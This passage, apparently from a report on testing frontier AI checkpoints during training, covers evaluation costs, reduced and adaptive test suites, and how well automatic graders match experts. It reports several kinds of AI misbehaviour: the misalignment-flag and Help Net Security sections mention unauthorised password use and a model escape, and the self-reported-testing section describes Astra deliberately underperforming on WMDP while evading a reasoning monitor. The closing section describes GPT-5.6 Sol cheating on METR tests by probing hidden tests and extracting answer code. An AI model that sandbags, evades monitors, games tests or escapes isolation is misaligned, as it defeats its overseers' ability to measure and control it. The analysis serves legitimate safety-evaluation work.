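OpenAI also tested Astra's hacking ability before release. In August 2026 it believed that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that more evidence and evaluations had convinced OpenAI by 1 September that it did. The tests helped change OpenAI's assessment before the model was released, which is the basic purpose of testing early, but this does not show whether testing an earlier checkpoint would have given the same result.

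Astra refuses some questions in the biological tests described in its card, which is a problem for anyone who runs one suite on a series of checkpoints. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes, and treats this score as a conservative upper bound. The indicative thresholds come from the performance of human experts.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
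|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Laboratory protocols, open-ended (108 questions) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the adjustment moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. If a script tested every checkpoint without this adjustment, the scores would fall as safety training took hold, even if the model's ability stayed the same. The adjusted score can instead overstate ability, because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. Testing helpful-only checkpoints avoids both problems.

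*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings on the released models. Both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A script could easily score several of the self-improvement tests. In one, the model has to write a small program that runs faster than a reference version and produces the same output. In another, it has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy. Both tests measure an ability that a developer would want to notice before training ends, since the model could use it on the company's own research. But the quoted results cover only the released models, so they do not show when the ability appeared.

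Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind combines automated safety evaluations with manual red-teaming, and that its Gemini documentation gives separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities. The article also describes a wider move among developers toward internal evaluation systems they can use throughout development. Neither description specifies how often models are tested.

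### Misalignment flags and reviews between stages

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it tracks misalignment flags across training steps during reinforcement learning to find new kinds of bad behaviour and the return of old ones. A monitor raises a flag when it judges that the model has acted in a way its developer did not intend, for example by using a password it had no permission to use. OpenAI uses the flags in its investigations and in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

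Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system, which is probably the source of many of these flags. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. This is much closer to continuous coverage than any capability testing developers have described.

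But the flags measure propensity rather than capability, and a comparison of two finished models shows that these can differ widely. For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34, yet Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra's lower count may mean that it is safer as far as unprompted misbehaviour goes, but the counts don't measure what it could do for someone who stole its weights and trained it to cooperate.

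A rising flag rate is ambiguous too. A model that can't find stored passwords can't misuse them, so the first flags for password misuse may reflect a new skill as well as a bad tendency. A change in the training tasks can also raise the rate. For example, if a developer introduces harder tasks halfway through a run, the model meets more obstacles and has more opportunities to cheat, even if its tendencies haven't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that the measurements depend on the tasks a model encounters and on what the monitors can detect, and that finding rare failures may take prolonged observation.

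OpenAI supplements the flags with fixed sets of test tasks. For the GPT-6.2 models, these included evading restrictions, misleading users and following unauthorized requests from other AI agents. Test behaviour did not exactly match behaviour in real use. Models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because a model would be expected to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. This gives some reason to trust comparisons between versions of a model even when the absolute rates are inaccurate, although OpenAI reported the pattern for different models, not for successive checkpoints of one run.

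The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 cover both the model and its safeguards. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less sure of the model's alignment then. Once employees or customers use the model, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

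A review between stages takes place when a model is about to leave training for internal use. By then the developer may have saved hundreds of checkpoints. The review is a good reason to run capability tests at that point, but it doesn't establish how many the developer ran earlier. The Astra card mentions a related gate. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use of the model, followed by a period of restricted deployment. These evaluations again test what the model tends to do.

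According to IT之家, OpenAI has also sped up its response to warnings by building a system that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. This speed matters most when a monitor catches the model doing something harmful. When a capability develops over weeks, the delay in responding comes mainly from how long the developer waits before testing.

### Weaknesses of self-reported testing

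Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that trained the models. METR's week with GPT-4.5 and Apollo Research's three-day test of a near-final version of Astra are partial exceptions. Apollo, which tests models for deception, examined the model's propensities. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised it was being tested in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

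The system cards are as vague about how often tests run as the policies are, and without intermediate scores readers can't judge whether the tests would have caught anything. Developers may have decent reasons to withhold the scores, because raw results from early checkpoints are noisy and easy to misread, and could reveal to competitors how a training method works. Developers could instead publish the number of checkpoints tested, the longest stretch of training between tests and whether any score passed an alert threshold, which would reveal less. Anthropic's list of six snapshots partly provides the first of these.

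A capable model could distort its own scores even if developers reported them honestly. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also instructed the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Testing every checkpoint might help, since a sudden drop of 16 points between neighbouring checkpoints would stand out. It would not help if the model had been underperforming since it first acquired the knowledge, because its scores would have stayed low.

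The GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, also raises the possibility that a model doing research work could alter evaluation code or results, and that the change could look like ordinary engineering. An automated suite is particularly vulnerable to this if AI agents maintain the scripts and no person reads the individual answers.

Honest testers can disagree even about a finished model. OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and tried less hard. That is a guess, and the evaluators may instead have measured different skills. A developer's estimate of the model's progress would have depended on which set of tests it used.

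## Cost estimates and measurements

The policies and system cards above don't give the cost of testing a checkpoint. A simple formula can estimate that cost as a share of the training run, and the amounts researchers have paid to run public agent benchmarks provide a rough check in dollars.

### The share of a training run

A model with N parameters (the weights it learns) performs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training also has to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the developer tests K checkpoints, and the model reads and writes E tokens in the tests on each one, testing takes about 2NEK operations. As a share of the run, this is

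2NEK / 6ND = EK / 3D.

The number of parameters cancels out, so the share is the same for a small model and a large one.

Suppose a suite has 100 agent tasks, the model attempts each task 16 times, and each attempt uses 500,000 tokens. E is then 800 million. For 1,000 checkpoints of a run on 15 trillion tokens,

(8 × 10^8 × 1,000) / (3 × 1.5 × 10^13) = 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

The real share is probably higher, because inference tends to use hardware less efficiently than training. During training, the chips can process many tokens at once because the whole text is available in advance. When generating text, the model has to finish one token before it starts the next, and the chips spend much of their time moving weights out of memory. If inference is a quarter as efficient as training, the share rises to about 7 percent.

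The estimate also depends on how the developer counts E. At each step of an attempt, the model needs the whole transcript so far. If an attempt has 100 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, a system that caches its earlier calculations processes each token once, or 500,000 in total. Without a cache, it would process about 25 million tokens, and the 1.8 percent estimate would rise to about 90 percent. Even with a cache, the formula omits the computation for attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. This computation grows with the length of the text and could be substantial at half a million tokens.

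Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. N then stands for the active parameters in both training and testing, so it still cancels out. Testing may use the hardware less efficiently, though, because a small batch of attempts can use many different groups of parameters, and the chips have to load each group for only a few tokens. Running many attempts together reduces this waste.

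Reinforcement learning needs a different denominator, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks. Let R be the number of tokens it generates in those attempts, and suppose the training algorithm learns from each once. Each token takes 2N operations to generate and 6N to learn from, so the share becomes EK / 4R. In a run with 1 trillion generated tokens, the suite above would take 2 percent of the computation for 100 checkpoints and 20 percent for 1,000. If inference is a quarter as efficient, generating the run's own tokens also takes more resources, so the shares rise to about 5 and 46 percent instead of quadrupling. A developer that wants to test every checkpoint during reinforcement learning may therefore need a smaller suite than it used in pretraining.

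### What researchers have paid

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Each attempt averaged about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens. The benchmarks covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service, but not cybersecurity, so the figures show what agent tests cost in general, not what a hazard suite would cost.

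Costs vary widely around that average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found from the leaderboard's records that a task on one software benchmark cost between 8 cents and $32, depending on the model's price and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Testing one agent once on the benchmarks he selected cost a median of roughly $800. At that price, a single pass on each of 1,000 checkpoints would cost $800,000, and 16 passes would cost nearly $13 million.

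Longer tasks cost more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that long AI research and development tasks cost a mean of $89.9 each with Claude Opus 4.7, $16.5 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with the two cheapest models. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents built interactive simulations from videos, with a limit of three hours and $60 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $14. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices from June 2026 for five software-agent benchmarks. One pass with a frontier model cost from $64 to $2,270, depending on the benchmark.

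The table scales some of these figures to 1,000 checkpoints.

| Source | Tasks | Model | One pass | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ndzomga | 50 software repairs | Median agent | $163 | $163,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | 500 software repairs | GPT-5.5 | $760 | $760,000 |
| *Video2World* | 222 simulations | GPT-6 Astra | about $1,300 | $1.3 million |
| *Video2World* | 222 simulations | Claude Fable 5.1 | about $3,100 | $3.1 million |
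| *Beyond Final Scores* | 100 research tasks (hypothetical number) | Claude Opus 4.7 | $8,990 | $9 million |

*TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens of new input, 50 cents for cached input and $30 for output. Suppose the model writes 1,000 of the 5,000 tokens that each step adds in the 100-step attempt above. The attempt then costs about $17, including $12 for rereading cached text. The full suite would cost about $28,000 per checkpoint, or $28 million for 1,000 checkpoints. These figures use the prices that outside customers pay. A developer's costs should be lower because it runs its own hardware and doesn't pay itself a profit margin, but customer prices still show which parts of an attempt cost the most.

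*LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, found a similar imbalance, with an estimated 2.78 billion input tokens and 60.5 million output tokens. The budget for collecting answers was $1,812, and grading added about $1,131 for the models that built the scoring criteria, checked sources and judged the results. Simpler grading can be much cheaper. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, a cheap model matched more than 10,000 predictions to outcomes for less than $50. The simulation cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another, the two for which the paper gives metered prices. Capture-the-flag challenges cost almost nothing to grade because a script can check for the hidden string, which is another reason to use them on every checkpoint.

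Falling prices won't necessarily make dangerous capability evaluations cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combines benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, some models' runs cost thousands of dollars, although the average cost stayed roughly constant. The software estimates come from only 21 data points and are very uncertain.

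A developer testing checkpoints is on the expensive side of this trend because the checkpoints come from its newest model. The cost can also rise within a single run if reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason for longer. But Gundlach and colleagues note that evaluation costs are plausibly tied to the cost of reinforcement learning, which also needs many long attempts. If both grow together, testing could become much more expensive in dollars while its share of the run's cost stays about the same.

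### Comparison with monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models gives an idea of how much overhead a developer will accept. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, though the overhead varies between workloads. Under the assumptions above, generating attempts accounts for a quarter of the operations in a reinforcement learning run, so monitoring every attempt would add about 5 percent to the run. If inference is a quarter as efficient as training, it would add about 11 percent.

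This is the same order of magnitude as the cost of testing 100 checkpoints with the agent suite. But monitoring and evaluation can't substitute for each other. OpenAI's monitoring also covers evaluations that involve tools, so it adds to the cost of evaluating the company's most capable models. A test suite that takes 7 percent of a run would take about 8.5 percent with monitoring.

### Preparing checkpoints and environments

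The formula leaves out the compute needed to make raw checkpoints usable. *No Second Run* tuned each checkpoint on about 6.3 billion tokens. Tuning takes 6N operations per token, the same as training, so tuning K checkpoints on F tokens each takes KF/D of the run's compute. For 1,000 checkpoints of the 15-trillion-token run, that is 42 percent, far more than the agent tests take. Tuning the 23 checkpoints in that paper's comparison would have taken only about 1.2 percent of its 11.8-trillion-token run. A developer could reduce this compute by using a much shorter round of tuning or choosing tests that raw checkpoints can handle.

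Kapoor and colleagues supported running agents directly on a local machine, in a container (a lightweight form of isolation), or on a separate virtual machine. They had to build the system that manages the virtual machines from scratch. By running hundreds of these machines at once, they cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

Stronger isolation costs more. After the July 2026 escape, OpenAI tightened its network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Anyone testing hacking skills can't easily avoid this expense, since a model skilled enough to trigger an alert may also be able to escape a weak sandbox.

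Staff time is harder to estimate. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week until Kapoor and colleagues built a common system that cut this to hours. Problems kept appearing once tests were running. Some scaffolds failed silently, which made models look less capable than they were, and a change to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds at once. The team had to exclude results from one customer-service benchmark because they discovered, after paying for the runs, that test data had leaked into the agent's examples.

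A fault like this in a checkpoint suite could spoil months of results. To replace them, the developer would need to fix the fault and rerun the tests on saved checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes. A large company can store that much, but it has to plan for it.

### Tests that outlast the interval

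Some tests take longer than the time between checkpoints. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, gives each run a budget of ten hours and 5 million tokens, counting output tokens double and cached input tokens at a tenth. A 100-day training run with 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints produces one every 2.4 hours, so the developer saves four more during a test that uses all ten hours.

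Extra hardware lets the developer test several checkpoints at once, which keeps the backlog from growing, but it doesn't make a ten-hour task finish sooner. If each checkpoint gets 1,600 ten-hour attempts, the developer needs about 6,700 environments running continuously. With attempts of about half an hour, the average in *Video2World*, it needs about 350, which is closer to the hundreds of virtual machines that Kapoor and colleagues used.

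A developer could pause training until the results arrive, but this would leave an expensive cluster idle for several hours after each save. For most checkpoints it makes more sense to continue training and accept a late alert. A ten-hour delay is about 0.4 percent of a 100-day run.

### Testing fewer items

The simplest way to save money is to ask fewer questions. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, from only 100 questions. They collected past answers from 395 language models across several benchmarks and used answers from some of these models to group similar questions. They then chose one question to represent each group, weighted by the group's size, and used a statistical model to estimate the likely answers to the rest. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and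 almost every model's error was within 4 points.

An error of 2 points is acceptable if the alert threshold has a margin. But the method assumes that a new model gets questions right and wrong in roughly the same pattern as older ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a rapid increase in capability, and recommend updating the chosen questions regularly.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. A random sample combined with a simple regression did better than most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods became much less accurate on models stronger than those used to fit them, and few then beat a simple average of the sampled questions. In a frontier run, a reduced suite may therefore work well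 until a checkpoint overtakes the developer's previous models, which is roughly when an accurate score starts to matter most. Averaging a random sample doesn't rely on data from earlier models, but with 100 questions and a score near 50 percent, its standard error is about 5 percentage points.

Another approach is to skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted scores from a model's results on other tests, with a median error below 15 percent of the score for 35 of 49 benchmarks. This could help a developer remove duplicate tests of general ability. It is a poor substitute for a hazard test, which is partly meant to find dangerous skills that have grown faster than general ability would suggest.

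Agent suites leave less room for cuts because they often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44 to 70 percent of them. The reduced benchmarks ranked agents much as the full ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 or more under the best selection method. Predictions of the actual scores were less reliable. Their R², the share of variation in scores they explain, was 0.90 in the easiest comparison and fell to 0.54 when the agents used for fitting were a random 80 percent of the total.

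An alert threshold depends on the actual score, so ranking models correctly isn't enough. Score predictions may be more accurate for checkpoints that share one scaffold, since the best R² among agents with the same scaffold was 0.89. A bigger problem is that the filter removes every task that earlier models almost always failed, which are the tasks where a new dangerous skill would show up. Ndzomga recommends keeping full runs for major capability transitions, but a developer that uses only the filtered tasks may not notice such a transition.

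### Choosing questions for each checkpoint

Adaptive testing gives each checkpoint questions that match its ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 61 to 94 saved checkpoints from each of six pretraining runs. It is the most direct evidence on how to shorten tests during training, although it used general benchmarks and its largest model had only 65 billion parameters.

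The method represents a model's ability as a number θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the discrimination a and difficulty b of every question from the past results of 102 other models. To test a checkpoint, the script gives it a question, updates the estimate of its ability θ, and then picks the unused question with the highest information, a²p(1 − p), where p is the checkpoint's estimated chance of answering correctly. Among questions with the same discrimination, the most informative are those the checkpoint has an even chance of answering correctly. A question with a 2 percent chance provides about a thirteenth as much information.

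With ten questions per benchmark, the method's ability estimates predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random questions. The estimates also fluctuated much less between checkpoints. With 500 questions, the advantage in predicting rank almost disappeared, with average errors of 8.3 and 9.1 places respectively. On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random sampling on both measures with one-fiftieth as many questions.

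The script can also stop when its estimate is precise enough. On one benchmark, reaching that precision took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed number would have been too large at some checkpoints and too small at others. Adaptive selection also avoided most mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

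This method is also less useful at the frontier. It can't rank the difficulty of questions that none of the 102 models could answer, so it gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A checkpoint that surpasses those models quickly reaches these questions, and the script can no longer choose well among them. The developer also has to express its alert threshold as an ability instead of a percentage. Because checkpoints answer different questions, their raw results are harder for another person to compare.

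### Stopping attempts early

Agent attempts often continue long after the outcome is clear. In one software repair described by Shi and colleagues, the agent made the correct change at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 earlier attempts, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both run after every step and base their predictions on signs such as repeated edits and unchanged error messages. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, the system stops the attempt and records the predicted result.

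On SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped about 35 percent of attempts early, which saved 26 percent of steps and 33 percent of input tokens. Its predictions were 95 percent accurate and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. On two other benchmarks, it saved 13 to 25 percent of steps, with accuracy between 89 and 97 percent.

For a hazard test, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size. The failure classifier is trained on older agents, so it might stop a stronger checkpoint's attempt that looks stuck but would have recovered. If a checkpoint succeeds in only 2 percent of attempts, a few such mistakes could hide the skill entirely. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring much more confidence to stop an apparent failure than an apparent success, but this would save less compute.

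Another form of early stopping needs no prediction. If the developer only wants to know whether the model can solve a task at least once in 16 attempts, it can stop after the first success. A model that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts on average, and one that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs about 11. Stopping early doesn't change the answer, but it gives a rougher estimate of how reliably the model solves the task. The attempts also have to run one after another or in small groups, so results take longer.

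### Mixing cheap and expensive tests

A developer can run different suites on different checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting with subsets of larger benchmarks and expanding to the full set when a model gets close to an area of concern. It also suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training.

In the 15-trillion-token example, suppose the developer gives every checkpoint 2,000 multiple-choice questions of 500 tokens each. This takes about 0.002 percent of the run's computation, or 0.009 percent at a quarter of the efficiency. The developer runs the agent suite only on every twentieth checkpoint, which takes 0.09 percent, or 0.36 percent at the lower efficiency. Tuning those 50 checkpoints on 6.3 billion tokens each adds 2.1 percent. The whole scheme takes about 2.5 percent at most, whereas tuning every checkpoint and running every test on it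 would take about 49 percent.

The saving leaves gaps of 300 billion training tokens, or 2 percent of the run, between agent tests. The developer can shorten a gap by running the agent suite early whenever multiple-choice scores jump or training changes phase. But the model's skill with tools may improve while those scores stay flat, and then nothing would prompt an early test. The untuned checkpoints in *No Second Run* had flat scores, which would not have prompted one.

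## Comparisons of automatic grading with expert judgement

Most tests that are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint are scored by a script, and scripts can score some hazards much better than others. For hacking, a script can check whether the model broke into a machine, but for biological weapons it can check only written answers or computer work that might help someone make one. A score can mislead because the script grades the work differently from an expert, or because the skill being measured matters little outside the test.

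### How a script scores different tasks

Answer matching is the simplest method. The script compares the model's choice with a key, as in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that OpenAI used on Astra. Some correct answers are guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4,

so a score of 40 percent corresponds to knowing only 20 percent of the answers.

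Harder questions can test more than recall. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory methods, 221 of them with an image. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. The hazard is that a model could give a non-specialist a virologist's advice. A correct answer does not show whether that person would notice a problem in the laboratory, describe it properly and have the manual skill to fix it.

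In hacking evaluations, the script can check directly whether the model's attack worked. It can look for the hidden string in a capture-the-flag challenge, or run the model's attack in an exploit task and test whether it takes control of the target, so an answer that only sounds plausible gets no credit. But the developer has already picked a target with a flaw in it, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can find a worthwhile target or stay hidden from the target's defenders.

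*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, extends this approach to biosecurity. It recommends using code to check the files an agent produces, because human and model graders are more subjective. Such checks suit biology done on a computer, but they can't show whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

Counting completed steps is a suitable way to grade long attacks. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network in which a full intrusion takes 32 steps. Suppose a model completes each step independently with probability p and stops at its first failure. It completes the whole attack with probability p^32, and on average it completes p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p) steps.

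| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

The step count gives a usable warning while complete intrusions are still rare. But steps differ in difficulty, so a model may stall at one hard step for most of a training run and then pass several at once. The count also doesn't measure whether someone would have interrupted the attack, unless the network has active defenders.

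In AI research engineering, the hazard is a model that speeds up the development of its successors with little human control. Many of the tasks that test for this produce a number, such as how fast a program runs, and the grading script only has to record it. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) argue in *PaperBench* that such scoring functions can't capture the full range of research work. Whoever wrote the task has already decided what to optimize and how to measure it, and those decisions are a large part of research.

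Laboratory protocols, attack plans and research reports are free text. A second model can grade them against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. For many biological tasks this is the only automatic method available. The score measures how well an answer matches the rubric, not whether the plan would work.

### A model judge for research code

PaperBench asks AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Working with the papers' authors, Starace and colleagues broke this work into 8,316 small pass-or-fail requirements. Before grading, the submitted code is rerun on a fresh machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off invented numbers as results. The final score is a weighted average of the results on each requirement.

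Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge. They tested it on partial replications of five papers that they had also graded by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most cost-effective judge, with an F1 of 0.83 at about $66 per paper. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed) with recall (the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed):

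F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Random grading scored 0.49, and the cheapest model they tried scored 0.59. The much more expensive o1 reached only 0.84, at $830 per paper.

Whether 0.83 is good enough depends on how the developer uses the score. The judge's accuracy was also 83 percent. If it erred equally often in both directions, a submission that met a share q of equally weighted requirements would score

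0.83q + 0.17(1 − q) = 0.17 + 0.66q.

A worthless submission would score 17 percent, and a true improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.6 points. The judge probably passes fewer than 17 percent of bad items, since several weak agents scored below 5 percent. A developer can correct for a constant error, but this is harder if the error changes as checkpoints improve and their mistakes become subtler. Switching to a newer judge halfway through a run causes a similar problem, unless the developer regrades the saved answers from earlier checkpoints.

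Five papers is a small sample, and Starace and colleagues left testing the judge on submissions designed to fool it to future work. They also offer a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, for about $10 per paper. The lower price would suit frequent testing, but o1's scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test, which means they explained less than a quarter of the variation.

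Agreement was lower for research reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three model judges with human graders and found a macro F1 (F1 averaged over the possible grades) of about 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was pass or fail. That was 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between humans. When graders could also give partial credit, the figure fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Part of the fall occurs because three grades offer more ways to disagree, but the result is still a reason to use many small pass-or-fail items rather than partial credit on each one.

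### Graders for biology answers

Expert review of laboratory protocols is slow and expensive. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* therefore introduced an automatic grader for them, which the research institute used on 11 models. A later RAND report checked such graders against experts more closely. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used 48 written answers about engineering hazardous bacteria. Each question had its own list of between 1 and 22 criteria. Three doctoral-level biologists graded every answer, and Dev and colleagues treated their average grade as the truth. They measured a grader's error as

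error = (1/n) × Σ |grader's score − experts' score| / length of the scale.

The best model grader, GPT-4.1, had an average error of 12.0 percent of the scale, compared with 18.7 percent for three people with no more than introductory college biology. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The choice of model matters a lot, since the other four models' errors ranged from 13.1 to 26.3 percent with the same simple prompt.

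An average error of this kind doesn't show whether the grader tends to score too high or too low. If the errors are random in direction, they mostly cancel out, and an average error of 12 points per answer leaves the mean over 48 answers off by about 2 points. But if the grader scores every answer 12 points too high, the mean is also 12 points too high.

A small older model, Mistral-7B, wrote all 48 answers. Its mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of a frontier checkpoint, which might write a fluent and detailed protocol with one fatal error. The graders are old too, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, so a current grader may do better. Dev and colleagues also graded 70 transcripts of agents trying to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. GPT-4.1's error on these was 3.8 percent, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. These transcripts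 are much easier to grade because they show how far the order got.

Elaborate grading procedures mostly didn't help. A single prompt containing the original rubric generally did at least as well as prompts rewritten by a model or optimized by software. The content of the rubric seems to matter more than the grading procedure. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, similarly found that writing a rubric for the specific task improved agreement with human graders the most.

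In one of the legal studies it reviews, comparing answers in pairs ranked them by quality more accurately than rubric scores did. A developer could use this method to check whether each checkpoint's protocol is better than the previous one's. An alert threshold would still need a fixed point of comparison, such as a reference answer that experts consider just good enough to cause concern.

*SoK* also concludes that no rubric judge is yet robust to manipulation. This is a particular worry during reinforcement learning, because if the graders that reward the model in training resemble the grader in the hazard suite, later checkpoints may learn to write outputs that get high scores from both.

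Experts can check an automatic grader by regrading a sample of the responses. *LabCompiler* (2026), which presents a system for turning imperfect laboratory protocols into executable ones, sampled 30 percent of the responses from each combination of model and category. Two of its eight biology experts scored each sampled response without knowing which model had written it or what scores the model judges had given it. No developer could do this for every checkpoint, but regrading a smaller sample every few weeks would show whether the grader's scores were drifting away from the experts' scores.

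### Code that passes its tests

Running the code removes some of these problems, but people may still reject work that passes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects and scored its work with tests it couldn't see. The model passed 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and judged none ready for the project to use. The four that passed would have taken an average of 26 minutes to fix.

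METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with four people who maintain such projects. They reviewed 296 code changes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The automatic score was on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

These figures are adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34 percent became 50 percent. Without that adjustment, the average gap was 35 percentage points.

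Much of this gap doesn't matter to an attacker, because many of the faults were missing documentation, poor style or inadequate tests, and an exploit can work despite them. In the 2025 comparison, three of the four submissions that passed did their main job correctly. The gap matters more for automated AI research, where other people or agents have to build on the code. Even there, METR points out that the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

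The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. When maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks, they found a valid solution for only one task. For an alarm, tests that are too lenient are safer than tests that are too strict.

The gap could widen during a training run, because reinforcement learning often rewards models for passing the same kind of test. METR suggested in 2025 that models may therefore do better on work that scripts can score than on other work. Its 2026 comparison found some sign that the gap was widening between successive models, but the result depended on which models the comparison included.

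### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

These grading comparisons mostly assume that the model tried to do the task. METR (2026) encountered cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

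| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

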